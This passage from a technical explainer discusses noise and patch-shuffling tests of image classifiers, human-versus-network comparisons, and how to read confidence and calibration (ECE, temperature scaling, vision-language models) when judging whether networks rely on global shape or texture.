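Colour survives even better. With noise of σ = 0.38, the average of the noise over all 50,176 pixels has a standard deviation of only 0.002 in each colour channel. A network that recognises flamingos because the picture is pink could therefore pass a very strong noise test. Converting the pictures to greyscale before adding noise rules this out.

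### How accuracy falls as noise increases

Weak noise usually changes few labels. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) relates this to the decision boundary, the set of pictures on which two classes have equal scores. If the boundary is roughly flat near the picture, random noise has to be about √d times as long as the shortest change that alters the label, where d is the number of pixel values and √d is the factor of 388 given earlier. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ has a length of about σ√d, so labels start to change when σ is comparable to the distance to the boundary.

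Only the component of the noise towards the boundary can change the label, and that component has standard deviation σ. If the boundary is 0.5 away, noise with σ = 0.1 crosses it only when this component exceeds five standard deviations, which happens about three times in ten million. At σ = 0.3, the label changes about 5% of the time.

With two classes and a flat boundary, random noise could never change the label more than half the time, however strong it was. Real networks do much worse, partly because noise that averages zero in the pixels doesn't average zero inside the network. ResNet-50's first pooling step keeps the largest of nine neighbouring filter responses, and the largest of nine values scattered around zero is nearly always positive. The noise therefore reaches later layers as something like a weak pattern across the whole image, which pushes the scores in a consistent direction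 and gives many different pictures the same label.

A network can fail on noisy pictures because the noise hides detail the network needs or because it adds detail that misleads the network. Blurring helps to tell these apart, since it removes high frequencies and adds nothing. If the network correctly classifies a picture blurred enough to remove everything above f*, but fails on the noisy version, the loss of fine detail doesn't fully explain the failure.

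### People against networks, 2017 and 2018

Early comparisons with people showed how much information in noisy images networks failed to use. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, asked 15 online workers to sort photographs into ten breeds of dog, with no time limit and example pictures available throughout. They added noise with a σ of 40, 80, 120, 160 or 200 on the 0–255 scale (0.16 to 0.78 on the 0–1 scale), and chose this range because people in a pilot test still did well at 100.

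People got 92.9% of clean pictures right, about the same as the networks (VGG16, ResNet-50 and a version of Google's Inception). With noise, people were much more accurate than the networks, even those that Dodge and Karam had fine-tuned on noisy pictures. Networks trained only on clean pictures assigned most of the noisiest ones to one or two breeds. Blur reduced people's accuracy faster than noise did, and the opposite was true for the networks. Blur and noise strength (σ) have no common scale, but the reversal suggests that the networks had particular trouble with the detail that noise adds.

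The scoring may have exaggerated people's lead over the networks. Each picture first appeared with the strongest noise, and was shown again with less noise only if the answer was wrong. After a correct answer, the experimenters counted all weaker noise levels as correct too. Someone guessing at random among ten breeds on each attempt would score 10% at σ = 200 but 27% by the third attempt, at σ = 120. The networks went through the same procedure, but a network that gives every noisy picture the same label gains nothing from extra attempts.

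In a laboratory follow-up, *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, Dodge and Karam showed pictures to eight people for 100 milliseconds, too short for any eye movement. The eight classes, which included flamingos, leopards and elephants, were much easier to tell apart than dog breeds. People classified 99.3% of clean pictures correctly, and they again did far better on noisy pictures than networks trained on clean ones. Networks fine-tuned on noise came close to people at most noise levels, but people stayed ahead at the strongest level.

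Dodge and Karam suggest that recognising objects in noise requires global information, while the filters in convolutional networks may be responding to texture. Their results fit this explanation but don't test it, since noise leaves colour and large parts visible as well as global shape. They acknowledge that colour alone might be enough to recognise the eight easy classes.

Geirhos and colleagues ran a larger experiment in 2018, with 82,880 trials across twelve kinds of degradation. Five people took the noise test, seeing each picture for 200 milliseconds and choosing among 16 categories. Nobody saw the same picture twice, which avoids the problem with repeated guesses, and converting the pictures to greyscale removed colour as a cue. People were far more accurate than ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet. When the noise was strong, ResNet-152 classified almost every picture as a bottle.

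The researchers then trained ResNet-50s from scratch on noisy pictures. A network trained on uniform noise beat people on uniform noise but was close to chance on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The reverse was also true. Even networks trained on eight types of picture, with one of these two noises left out, got only 11% to 14% right on the missing noise, compared with about 6% for chance and over 70% for a network trained on that noise.

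Both kinds of noise leave the outline visible, and the researchers' informal comparisons suggest that people find them about equally hard. A network that had learned to recognise outlines in general should have coped with both, but these networks had apparently learned to cope with only one particular kind. A network's high score on noise used in its training is therefore weak evidence that it uses global shape, and a low score on unfamiliar noise is weak evidence that it can't.

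### Fine-grained noise and smoother noise

Changing the spectrum of the noise gives a better indication of which spatial frequencies a network uses. Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, tested 20 people and eight networks with two kinds of noise. One was ordinary Gaussian noise, independent at each pixel. The other had a spectrum like that of natural images, so it looked like blotches of many sizes and hid coarse and fine detail about equally.

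The strength of the picture is its share of the mix of picture and noise, from 0 (only noise) to 1 (only the picture). A curve fitted to each observer's accuracy gives the share at which that observer reaches 50%. A lower share is better because it means the observer reaches 50% accuracy with more noise.

| | Independent Gaussian noise | Blotchy noise |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.255 | 0.315 |
| Networks | 0.535 | 0.446 |

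At these thresholds, people tolerated nearly three parts of independent noise to one part of picture, and networks tolerated less than one. People found the blotchy noise harder than the independent noise, as expected if they were using the coarse outline. Networks showed the opposite pattern, although independent noise leaves that outline almost untouched.

Jang and colleagues were surprised, because averaging over a small area should remove most independent noise, and they conclude that the networks failed to pool information in this way. The reversal of the human order is better evidence of reliance on fine detail than a low score on one kind of noise, because a network that was simply bad with noisy pictures would not be expected to reverse the order. But unfamiliar high-frequency patterns could still have disrupted the networks. The limitation was not built into the architecture, since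 a VGG-19 trained on both kinds of noise had lower thresholds than all 20 people and, like them, did better with independent noise.

### How current models compare with people

Jang and Tong (2025), in *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks*, tested six standard convolutional networks trained on clean ImageNet pictures. To recognise noisy pictures, the networks needed a much stronger signal relative to the noise than people did. Training them on noisy versions of just 800 photographs brought them to about the human level.

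Models trained on huge collections of web pictures are harder to judge, because a good score on noise may only reflect familiarity with it. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) make this point in *LAION-C*, which compared 58 vision models with 19 people on six artificial distortions, such as mosaics and overlaid geometric shapes, designed to be rare even on the web. They left out Gaussian noise because web pictures already contain plenty of it. The best models matched or beat the best people on the six unfamiliar distortions, so they probably match people on noise too.

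*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models and people make mistakes on the same pictures. The human results came from earlier experiments, including some with uniform noise. The main measure, error consistency, is 0 when two observers' mistakes coincide as often as chance predicts and 1 when they make mistakes on exactly the same pictures.

Convolutional networks made mistakes fairly similar to people's under mild noise, but their error consistency with people was almost zero under strong noise. A network that calls every image a bottle would produce this result, since it is right only about bottles. Across the distortions as a whole, vision-language models made the most human-like mistakes, but no model agreed with people as well as people agreed with one another.

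The change between mild and strong noise is a good reason to report each level separately. Xu and colleagues also left out the levels at which people could only guess. People scored above chance in 54 of the 65 conditions. In the other 11, a model's failure or its agreement with people means little. A tester planning a noise experiment should first show the noisiest pictures to a few people to check that they can do better than guess.

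### Noise and shuffling on the same pictures

Gavrikov and colleagues applied both kinds of damage to the same pictures. They used 1,200 cue-conflict images, each with the shape of one class and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. A vision-language model chose among 16 classes, and either the shape's class or the texture's class counted as a valid answer. Two scores summarise the answers:

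cue accuracy = share of shape answers + share of texture answers

shape bias = share of shape answers / cue accuracy

On the unaltered images, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, an open vision-language model, had a cue accuracy of 82.6% and a shape bias of 59.2%. It therefore chose the shape for about 49% of the images, the texture for 34%, and neither for the remaining 17%.

The researchers then added increasingly strong Gaussian noise to all colour channels and clipped the result to 0–1. In a separate test, they shuffled smaller and smaller patches. They did not retrain the models. The table shows the most extreme shape bias they report in each direction, including results for a second, larger model, InternVL-Chat 1.1. Noise strength in the table is given as σ, converted from the reported variances of 0.5 and 0.3.

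| Model | Unaltered | Noise | Shuffled 28×28-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 59.2% | 89.5% (σ = 0.71) | 8.4% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | 68.3% | 91.7% (σ = 0.55) | 6.1% |

With the same weights and the same question, the model chose the shape in nine out of ten valid answers when the images were noisy and in fewer than one in ten when they were shuffled. Rewording the question had a much smaller effect, with shape bias ranging from 49% to 72%. The experiment confirms that noise favours shape and shuffling favours texture, at least on these images.

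Both kinds of damage also reduced cue accuracy, but shape bias doesn't reflect this because its calculation excludes wrong answers. A model that gives 68 shape answers and 8 texture answers per 100 images has a shape bias of 89.5%, as does a model that gives 34 and 4. Compared with LLaVA-NeXT's results on unaltered images, the first model would have gained shape answers, while the second would have lost some shape answers and a larger share of its texture answers.

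Gavrikov and colleagues found that as the damage increased, accuracy on the surviving cue rose at first while accuracy on the other fell. Beyond some point one cue was gone completely, and they no longer describe the effect as steering the model. All their results stayed well above chance, which is 12.5% for cue accuracy because two of the 16 answers are valid. Guessing would give a shape bias of about 50%, so guessing can't explain shape biases near 90% or 8%.

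LLaVA-NeXT's 89.5% shape bias under noise shows that shape is still available in the picture and that the model can use it, but it doesn't measure how much the model relies on shape. On unaltered images, a model that always chooses the texture when it can make it out, and otherwise uses the shape, would have a shape bias near 0, while a model that always chooses the shape would have one near 100%. Once noise had hidden the texture, both would score near 100%. Similarly, the 8.4% after shuffling shows that LLaVA-NeXT can use texture, not that it prefers to.

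The 59.2% on unaltered images is a better measure of the model's preference, but only for images in which the two cues disagree. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the fur and the outline both indicate "cat", so a model could use either or both. Testing whether it needs the outline requires a region swap on ordinary photographs, with the controls described earlier.

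## Reading confidence on rearranged and noisy images

Accuracy counts a zebra image that a classifier barely gets right the same as one it labels correctly with 99% confidence. The classifier's probabilities can reveal damage from a region swap or noise before any label changes. But they are easy to misread, partly because people use "confidence" for several different quantities.

### Four quantities

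| Quantity | Definition |
|---|---|
| Confidence | the probability of the top answer |
| True-class probability | the probability of the right label, whether or not it came top |
| Entropy | −Σ p_i ln p_i, which is larger when the probability is spread over more classes |
| Calibration error | the average gap between confidence and accuracy over many pictures |

When a classifier's answer is right, its confidence is the probability it assigns to the true class, but when it is wrong with 90% confidence, the true class has a probability of at most 10%.

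Entropy can distinguish predictions that have the same confidence. Suppose a classifier assigns a zebra image with swapped regions 50% for zebra and 50% for horse. For a noisy zebra image, it assigns 50% for zebra and splits the rest equally among 999 other classes. Confidence is 50% for both images, but entropy is 0.69 for the first, where the classifier has narrowed the answer down to two animals, and 4.15 for the second, out of a maximum of 6.91.

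The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts n answers into bins by confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compares each bin B_m's accuracy with its average confidence:

ECE = Σ (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

The table gives invented results for 100 photographs before and after a region swap.

| | Originals | Swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 55% |
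| Mean confidence | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Mean confidence of right answers | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Mean confidence of wrong answers | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Mean true-class probability | 0.85 to 0.87 | 0.46 to 0.58 |

Accuracy falls by 35 points and mean confidence by only 12, so the gap between them grows from 0.02 to 0.25. More than half of the fall in mean confidence comes from the increase in wrong answers. If right and wrong answers had kept their original average confidence of 0.94 and 0.74, mean confidence would still have fallen to 0.85. True-class probability reflects the damage much better than confidence does.

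ECE can't be smaller than the overall gap. Suppose the classifier gives 60 of the swapped pictures a confidence of 0.95 and gets 39 right, and gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.575 and gets 16 right. The gaps are 0.30 and 0.175, and their weighted average is 0.25, the same as the overall gap. If the classifier were overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other, ECE would exceed the overall gap, because the two errors would add in ECE but offset each other in the overall gap.

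A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado et al., 2019) points out that a model that ignores the picture and always returns the overall frequency of each class is perfectly calibrated. Testers therefore also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, using the AUROC, which is the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means no separation.

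### Why confidence can survive a region swap

A network that adds up local evidence loses little of it in a coarse swap. In BagNet-17, about 15% of the windows cross a seam after a quadrant swap. Suppose the zebra logit exceeds the horse logit by 4 on the original picture, every window contributes equally to that lead, and windows on a seam contribute nothing after the swap. The lead falls to 3.4, and with only these two classes, confidence falls from 98.2% to 96.8%. An 8×8 shuffle leaves 21% of the windows intact, so the lead falls to 0.84 and confidence to 70%, but the label is still correct.

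Softmax hides much of this loss, because confidence barely changes while the true class has a large lead. The tester can instead record the log-odds of the true class, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability. A fall from 99.9% to 99% lowers the log-odds by 2.3, more than the 1.7 for a fall from 70% to 30%.

### Shuffling and adversarially trained networks

*Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang and Zhu, 2019) compared how shuffling affects standard and adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training slightly changes each training picture, in roughly the direction that most increases the network's error, and teaches the network to give the right label anyway.

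The networks were ResNet-18s pretrained on ImageNet. For each of two datasets, nine networks were trained adversarially and one normally. An "underfit" network was also trained on ordinary pictures, and its accuracy was about as low as that of some adversarially trained networks. No network was trained on shuffled pictures. The table gives results for Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 257 categories. The shuffle columns count only pictures that the same network classified correctly before the shuffle. The fractions are the largest change that adversarial training could make to a pixel value, on the 0–1 scale.

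| Network | Originals | 2×2 | 4×4 | 8×8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.3% | 84.8% | 51.5% | 10.8% |
| Underfit | 69.0% | 75.6% | 33.4% | 6.0% |
| Adversarial, 1/255 | 79.1% | 78.1% | 35.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 76.5% | 74.3% | 30.8% | 9.0% |
| Adversarial, 4/255 | 72.2% | 68.5% | 26.5% | 8.2% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 66.4% | 58.1% | 20.1% | 7.7% |

On the two coarser grids, networks with stronger adversarial training had larger losses. Zhang and Zhu conclude that adversarially trained networks depend more on shape and less on texture than standard networks do.

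This can't be the whole explanation, because the underfit network, which had no adversarial training, also lost more than the standard network, presumably because a weaker classifier has narrower margins. On the 4×4 grid it did slightly worse than the network with the weakest adversarial training. The network with the strongest adversarial training provides better evidence, because it had nearly the same original accuracy as the underfit network but was 17 points behind it on the 2×2 grid and 13 points behind on the 4×4 grid.

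Results on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64×64-pixel images, were similar for coarse grids. After a 2×2 shuffle, the standard network classified 66.7% of images correctly, compared with 41.1% for the network with the strongest adversarial training. After an 8×8 shuffle, the standard network did worse, at 4.5% compared with 6.8%, but hardly any local features were left in those images.

Adversarially trained networks handled some altered pictures better than standard networks and others worse. When Zhang and Zhu removed the high spatial frequencies from the Caltech-256 photographs, the standard network got 15.8% right and an adversarially trained one got 71.1%. When they removed the low frequencies instead, the figures were 16.5% and 3.6%. This supports their conclusion that adversarial training makes networks rely more on coarse content, though coarse content includes large patches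 of colour as well as outlines.

The evidence about confidence is much more limited. It consists of one picture of a cake, shuffled on several grids, with the probability that different networks gave to "cake". The standard network stayed highly confident in the true class, as a network that adds up local evidence would, while the probability from the adversarially trained networks fell sharply. The example can't be typical of every grid, because the standard network was wrong about nearly nine pictures in ten on the 8×8 grid and can't have given the true class a high probability on those. The average log-odds of the true class over the whole test set would have been better evidence.

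*Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021) reports a related test on a detector, a network that draws boxes around objects and labels them. The researchers swapped random patches inside each box three times. For most categories, the detector gave the same label with similar confidence, including for a shark it had mistaken for an airplane. The researchers took this as confirmation of a texture bias. But the patches also contained local shape, and three swaps may leave much of an object in place.

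### How many right answers were confident

Burgert and colleagues more recently scored shuffled photographs under two rules, one counting every correct top answer and the other counting only those with more than 50% confidence. On the 6×6 shuffle, the standard ResNet-50 had relative accuracies of 0.361 and 0.276 under these rules. Multiplying these by the original accuracies of 0.962 and 0.954 gives about 278 and 211 correct answers out of 800 photographs, so about three quarters of the correct answers still had more than 50% confidence.

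The same calculation for the other conditions gives the share of right answers above 50%:

| Network | Originals | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Bilateral filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 99% | 94% | 76% | 94% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 99% | 98% | 92% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 100% | 97% | 86% | 96% |

When these networks recognised a shuffled object, they were usually not choosing between close alternatives. But the table covers only correct answers, so it doesn't show whether the standard ResNet-50 was overconfident about the 522 shuffled photographs it got wrong. The 50% also applies to broad categories, so a network that split its confidence evenly among ten breeds of dog would count as 100% confident in "dog", even though it gave each breed only 10%.

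One network can be more accurate than another on damaged images without being more confident. ConvNeXtV2 classified more of the 6×6 shuffles correctly than the modern ResNet-50 did, but a smaller share of its correct answers had confidence above 50%.

### How noise changes the scores

Noise can flatten the scores or push them towards one wrong class. In a network like ResNet-50, the score for class c is a weighted sum z_c = w_c · h + b_c, where h lists how strongly each pattern occurred, w_c is the list of weights for the class, and b_c is a constant. As a rough model, noise changes h into

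a · h + u

Here a is the share of the picture's own signal that survives, and u is the response to the noise, which is about the same for every picture. As the noise gets stronger, a shrinks towards zero and the scores depend more on u. If u raises no class's score above the others, the scores move closer together and confidence falls. If u happens to match one class's weights, that class gets the highest score on every picture, possibly with high confidence.

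The table shows both cases for two classes, zebra and window screen, with zebra originally ahead by 6. In the last column, the noise favours window screen by 5(1 − a).

| Surviving signal a | Neutral noise | Noise that resembles a window screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | zebra, 99.8% | zebra, 99.8% |
| 0.5 | zebra, 95.3% | zebra, 62.2% |
| 0.1 | zebra, 64.6% | window screen, 98.0% |

In the last column, confidence falls and then rises again as the noise increases, so average confidence can be the same for mild noise as for noise that has destroyed the picture. The true-class probability falls throughout, so recording it distinguishes the two cases.

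Sun and Lampert (2018), in *KS(conf)*, found this pattern in NASNetAlarge, one of the most accurate networks of the time. They turned random pixels black or white in 100,000 ImageNet test images. The network's confidence fell until 60% of the pixels had changed, then rose. When every pixel was randomly black or white, the network was more confident than on the original images and always answered "window screen".

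The five networks that Sun and Lampert tested became less confident as the σ of the Gaussian noise rose from 5 to 100 on the 0–255 scale. The strongest setting is about the same as the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. On clean images, most of the networks gave many answers with confidence close to 1, but this peak gradually disappeared as the noise increased.

Sun and Lampert wanted to detect from confidence alone that a network was receiving unusual pictures. Their method records confidence on normal pictures, then finds the largest difference between the cumulative distribution of those values and that of a new batch. For a batch of m pictures and a false alarm rate α, the alarm threshold is about

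√(−0.5 ln(α/2) / m)

With 1,000 pictures and a false alarm rate of 1%, the alarm threshold is 0.05. For example, a rise from 40% to 46% in the share of answers below 90% confidence would trigger an alarm. Noise with σ = 5 was not reliably detectable for VGG-19 or NASNetAlarge, even in large batches, and noise with σ = 10 was almost undetectable for NASNetAlarge. Strong noise was detectable for all five networks.

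These experiments used no labels, so they show that confidence falls under Gaussian noise but not whether it falls as fast as accuracy. A fall in average confidence is also an unreliable sign that images differ from the training data, because the networks were more confident overall on photographs of bobcats, which were not among their training classes, than on normal pictures.

Low confidence can also be misleading. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) describes a classifier that correctly labelled a picture of a hamster with coloured pixel noise, but with very low confidence. The paper treats this as a hint that the model relied on local texture. The noise may equally have added misleading detail, and one image isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

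### Calibration under corruption

Ovadia and colleagues could compare confidence with accuracy because they had labels for the images. They tested a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using 16 types of corruption at five strengths each. The table gives the median and upper quartile of ECE across the corrupted versions of each dataset.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
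|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Accuracy and calibration got worse as corruption got stronger. The figures combine noise with blur, weather effects and other damage, so they don't give the calibration error for Gaussian noise alone.

An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. If one network is 90% confident that a noisy picture is a bottle and another is 90% confident that it is a window screen, the ensemble's confidence in either label is at most 50%. Separately trained networks tend to agree on ordinary pictures and disagree more on strange ones, which lowers confidence where accuracy is low. Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit.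 Doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't help, so the benefit didn't come from size alone.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is a cheaper correction, which divides every score by the same number T before the softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

The tester chooses the temperature T so that the probabilities fit a held-out set of clean pictures as well as possible. Dividing scores of 5, 3 and 1 by T = 2 gives 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, and confidence falls from 86.7% to 66.5%. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

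Because T is fixed, it doesn't adjust for the damage in a particular picture. If clean pictures need T = 1.5 and heavy noise needs T = 3, a fit on clean pictures leaves the classifier overconfident on noisy ones. This is consistent with Ovadia and colleagues' results, in which temperature scaling lowered ECE but left much of the error that corruption caused. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) also found that temperature scaling often helped on corrupted CIFAR-100 pictures but worked much less well under severe corruption, especially Gaussian and other noise. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that it made almost no difference on satellite images with heavy artificial cloud. For models pretrained on Earth observation data, average ECE was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after.

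Whether the temperature T is above or below 1 probably explains some of the variation. An overconfident classifier needs T above 1, which lowers confidence on all pictures and so still helps somewhat on damaged ones. A classifier that is underconfident on clean pictures needs T below 1, which raises confidence on all pictures, including those it gets wrong. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) reports that the best temperatures for one collection of chest X-rays were between 0.75 and 0.82, and that using them on a different collection raised confidence in wrong answers. Those X-rays differed in origin and had no added corruption, but a low T would have the same effect on noisy pictures.

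A tester should therefore report ECE with and without temperature scaling at each noise level, and give the value of T. Fitting a separate T for each noise level shows how much rescaling could reduce ECE, but this only works in deployment if the user knows how noisy each image is.

### Newer classifiers can be underconfident

Corruption makes older image classifiers overconfident, but not all recent ones. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) compared older and newer models on ImageNet-C. The older models had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) on corrupted images than on ordinary ones, while the newer models had a substantially lower one. ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even on severely corrupted images.

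ECE can fall even when a model has become no better at judging its own answers. Suppose a classifier is right 85% of the time on clean pictures with an average confidence of 65%, and noise lowers its accuracy to 65% and its confidence to 55%. The gap halves from 20 points to 10 only because accuracy fell further than confidence, which was too low to begin with. A plot of accuracy and mean confidence against σ shows this, but ECE alone does not.

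Calibration and the ability to rank classes can also fail separately. *CRS-Bench* (2026) tested medical image models on corrupted images and found a correlation of only 0.63 between the loss of ranking ability and the loss of calibration. Some models still ranked the classes well while their probabilities became much less accurate.

### Vision-language models

Users can get two kinds of confidence from a chat-style model. They can ask the model to state a percentage or, if the developer allows it, read the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of its answer.

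Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, asked GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, all long since replaced, to state their confidence in answers about noisy, blurred and compressed pictures. Calibration error rose with the strength of the damage, most clearly for Gaussian noise on a set of 36 easy questions. Asked what was on a sheep, GPT-4 Vision first gave the right answer, a tag on its ear, with 95% confidence. With moderate noise, it answered with the same confidence that there was nothing unusual. The models sometimes declined to answer about badly damaged pictures, and the researchers excluded these replies from both the accuracy and confidence results. This is reasonable, since refusing is better than guessing, but a tester should also report the refusal rate.

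Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared stated confidence with word probabilities in two small open models. Each model chose among four labels for food photographs, with 100 photographs per condition. Across 19 conditions, Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 and usually separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Its word probabilities separated them with an AUROC above 0.9 in most conditions.

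Both signals failed when Ferdous darkened the pictures to 15% of their brightness and added Gaussian noise. The table gives the results for Qwen2-VL-2B.

| | Clean | Dark and noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99% | 22% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| AUROC of word probabilities | 0.92 | 0.62 |

Chance is 25%, so the model had essentially stopped recognising the food, yet its stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and the word probabilities by 0.06. Temperature scaling with T = 0.5 raised ECE on the dark and noisy pictures from 0.65 to 0.76. That T was the best for clean pictures, where a stated confidence of about 0.9 was too low for 99% accuracy. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of noise from that of darkness.

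Word probabilities are not always informative, even on clean images. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) reports that a compressed version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a nearly constant confidence of 0.999 on a set of questions but answered only 55.6% of them correctly.

In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) compared models' confidence on the same question before and after the image was corrupted. They used 13 models, 849 multiple-choice questions and 19 types of corruption. Of the answers that were right on clean images, 77% stayed right, and the models' average confidence in them fell by only 0.02.

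Sui and colleagues calculated the distance between confidence and correctness for each answer. This distance is 1 − confidence for a right answer and the confidence itself for a wrong one. When a right answer with confidence p becomes a wrong one with confidence q, the distance grows by p + q − 1. The average growth was 0.679, so p and q averaged 0.84. Since p can't exceed 1, the new wrong answers had an average confidence of at least 0.679.

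So these models often switched to wrong answers while staying confident. The 23% overstates how often this would happen on ordinary questions, because the researchers chose questions whose answers were sensitive to corruption. That choice doesn't as easily explain why the models were so confident in their new wrong answers.

### Confident answers without a recognisable object

A classifier can be confident and right about a picture in which people can't recognise anything. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) searched for small sets of pixels that keep a classifier's confidence high when all the others are masked. On CIFAR-10, classifiers stayed confident with 95% of the picture masked, leaving about 51 of 1,024 pixels. People could not make out any meaningful features in those pixels. On ImageNet, pixels from the border of the picture were enough to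 train and test a classifier.

Unlike an adversarial attack, this method leaves the pixels it keeps unchanged. The paper argues that the remaining patterns predict the class within the benchmark, so a classifier that uses them scores well on ordinary test pictures. They might not predict it outside the benchmark. Using an ensemble or randomly dropping input pixels during training reduced the problem.

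A region swap leaves nearly all such patterns intact. So if a classifier is still 95% confident that a rearranged picture shows a zebra, the reason could be the stripes, an ear or a few pixels of savannah at the edge. High confidence alone is weak evidence that the classifier has recognised any part of the animal.

### When high confidence is a mistake

A rearranged photograph of a zebra is still a photograph of a zebra, so high confidence in "zebra" is not an error in itself. The confidence is justified if, on images altered in the same way, such answers are right about as often as the confidence implies. A classifier that is right on about 95% of the 2×2 shuffles to which it gives 95% confidence is well calibrated on them, however little it uses global shape. In the worked example at the start, only 39 of the 60 answers given with 95% confidence were right (65%), so the classifier was overconfident.

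Human results on the same kind of image help explain a network's confidence. People still recognise nearly all 3×3 shuffles, so high confidence on them is unsurprising. People often fail on 8×8 shuffles, so a network that is confident and right on those is using details that people miss or ignore. The tester should check whether those details come from the object or the background. No class is right for an image of pure noise, so high confidence on one is a mistake.

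To test whether a classifier relies on global shape, the tester should compare the log-odds of the true class on a rearranged picture with those on a control that has the same seams and cuts. Calibration doesn't show this. Suppose the log-odds average 4 when the quadrants are in order, separated by grey bands, and 2.5 when the quadrants are swapped, with the same bands. The probability of the true class falls only from about 98% to 92% and few labels change, but the classifier has lost more than a third of its evidence for that class. Unless the loss comes from the change in each quadrant's position, that evidence came from how the quadrants were arranged relative to one another.

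## Confirming a claim about global shape with other tests

If a classifier loses much more accuracy when the quadrants of a picture are swapped than when they stay in place, with the same grey bands between them in both cases, that is good evidence that it uses global shape. But this evidence comes from photographs in which coat, ears and outline all indicate the same animal. Other tests use pictures in which the cues disagree, or in which only the arrangement differs.

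| Question left open by a swap or noise test | Test to add |
|---|---|
| Which cue decides the label when shape and texture disagree? | Cue conflict |
| Can the classifier recognise a shape with no texture inside it? | Silhouettes, whole and rearranged |
| Does a broken layout change the network's internal response, whatever the label? | Odd one out |
| Can the classifier name an object from the arrangement of its pieces? | Visual anagrams |

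### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues made their cue-conflict pictures with style transfer, an algorithm that gives one picture the surface of another. It passes a photograph of a cat and an image of elephant skin through a trained network. For the cat, it records how strongly the filters in a deep layer respond at each position, which preserves the contours. For the skin, it records only a Gram matrix for each of several layers:

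G_ij = Σ_p F_i(p) · F_j(p)

Here F_i(p) is the response of filter i at position p. Because the sum runs over all positions, the matrix shows which patterns occur together but not where. The algorithm then adjusts the pixels of a new picture until its filter responses resemble the cat's and its Gram matrices resemble the skin's.

The researchers combined photographs of objects on white backgrounds with texture images to make 1,280 pictures in 16 categories. They used only photographs and textures that all four of their networks classified correctly, so each cue was recognisable by itself. For a picture of a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50's top answer was "Indian elephant", with 63.9% confidence.

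Shape bias counts only answers that match the picture's shape or its texture. Suppose a network labels 1,000 cue-conflict pictures and gives 154 shape answers, 546 texture answers and 300 others. Its shape bias is 154 / (154 + 546), or 22%. If a change in training reduces its texture answers to 50, its shape bias rises to 154 / 204, or 75%, even though the network gives no more shape answers than before.

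Shape bias was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial fraction of the pictures seemed hard for both people and networks, which these scores don't reflect.

### What remains of the texture-bias claim

One of the three objections Burgert and colleagues raise to this experiment is that the texture cue also carries colour and pieces of contour. In one picture, a boat has the "texture" of chairs, so a network that answers "chair" may be responding to local shape.

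Second, style transfer covers the background as well as the object, which can favor texture in a network that averages its final maps. Suppose a cat fills 16 of the 49 cells in ResNet-50's last map, and its shape adds 2 to the cat score in each of them. Elephant skin fills all 49 cells and adds 1 to the elephant score in each. After averaging, the elephant leads by 1.00 to 0.65, even though shape adds twice as much as texture in each cell the cat fills. If the skin covered only the cat, the cat would lead by 0.65 to 0.33.

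Doshi and colleagues tested this on 86 models, using cue-conflict pictures with the background texture masked out. Masking raised shape bias consistently and substantially. For ordinary networks, the increase was about as large as the one from training on pictures repainted in artistic styles. Masking also gives the object a clean edge against a plain background, so part of the increase may come from a clearer outline.

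The third objection is about the silhouette icons that people clicked to answer. The instructions said there was no right or wrong answer, but this doesn't remove the icons' influence.

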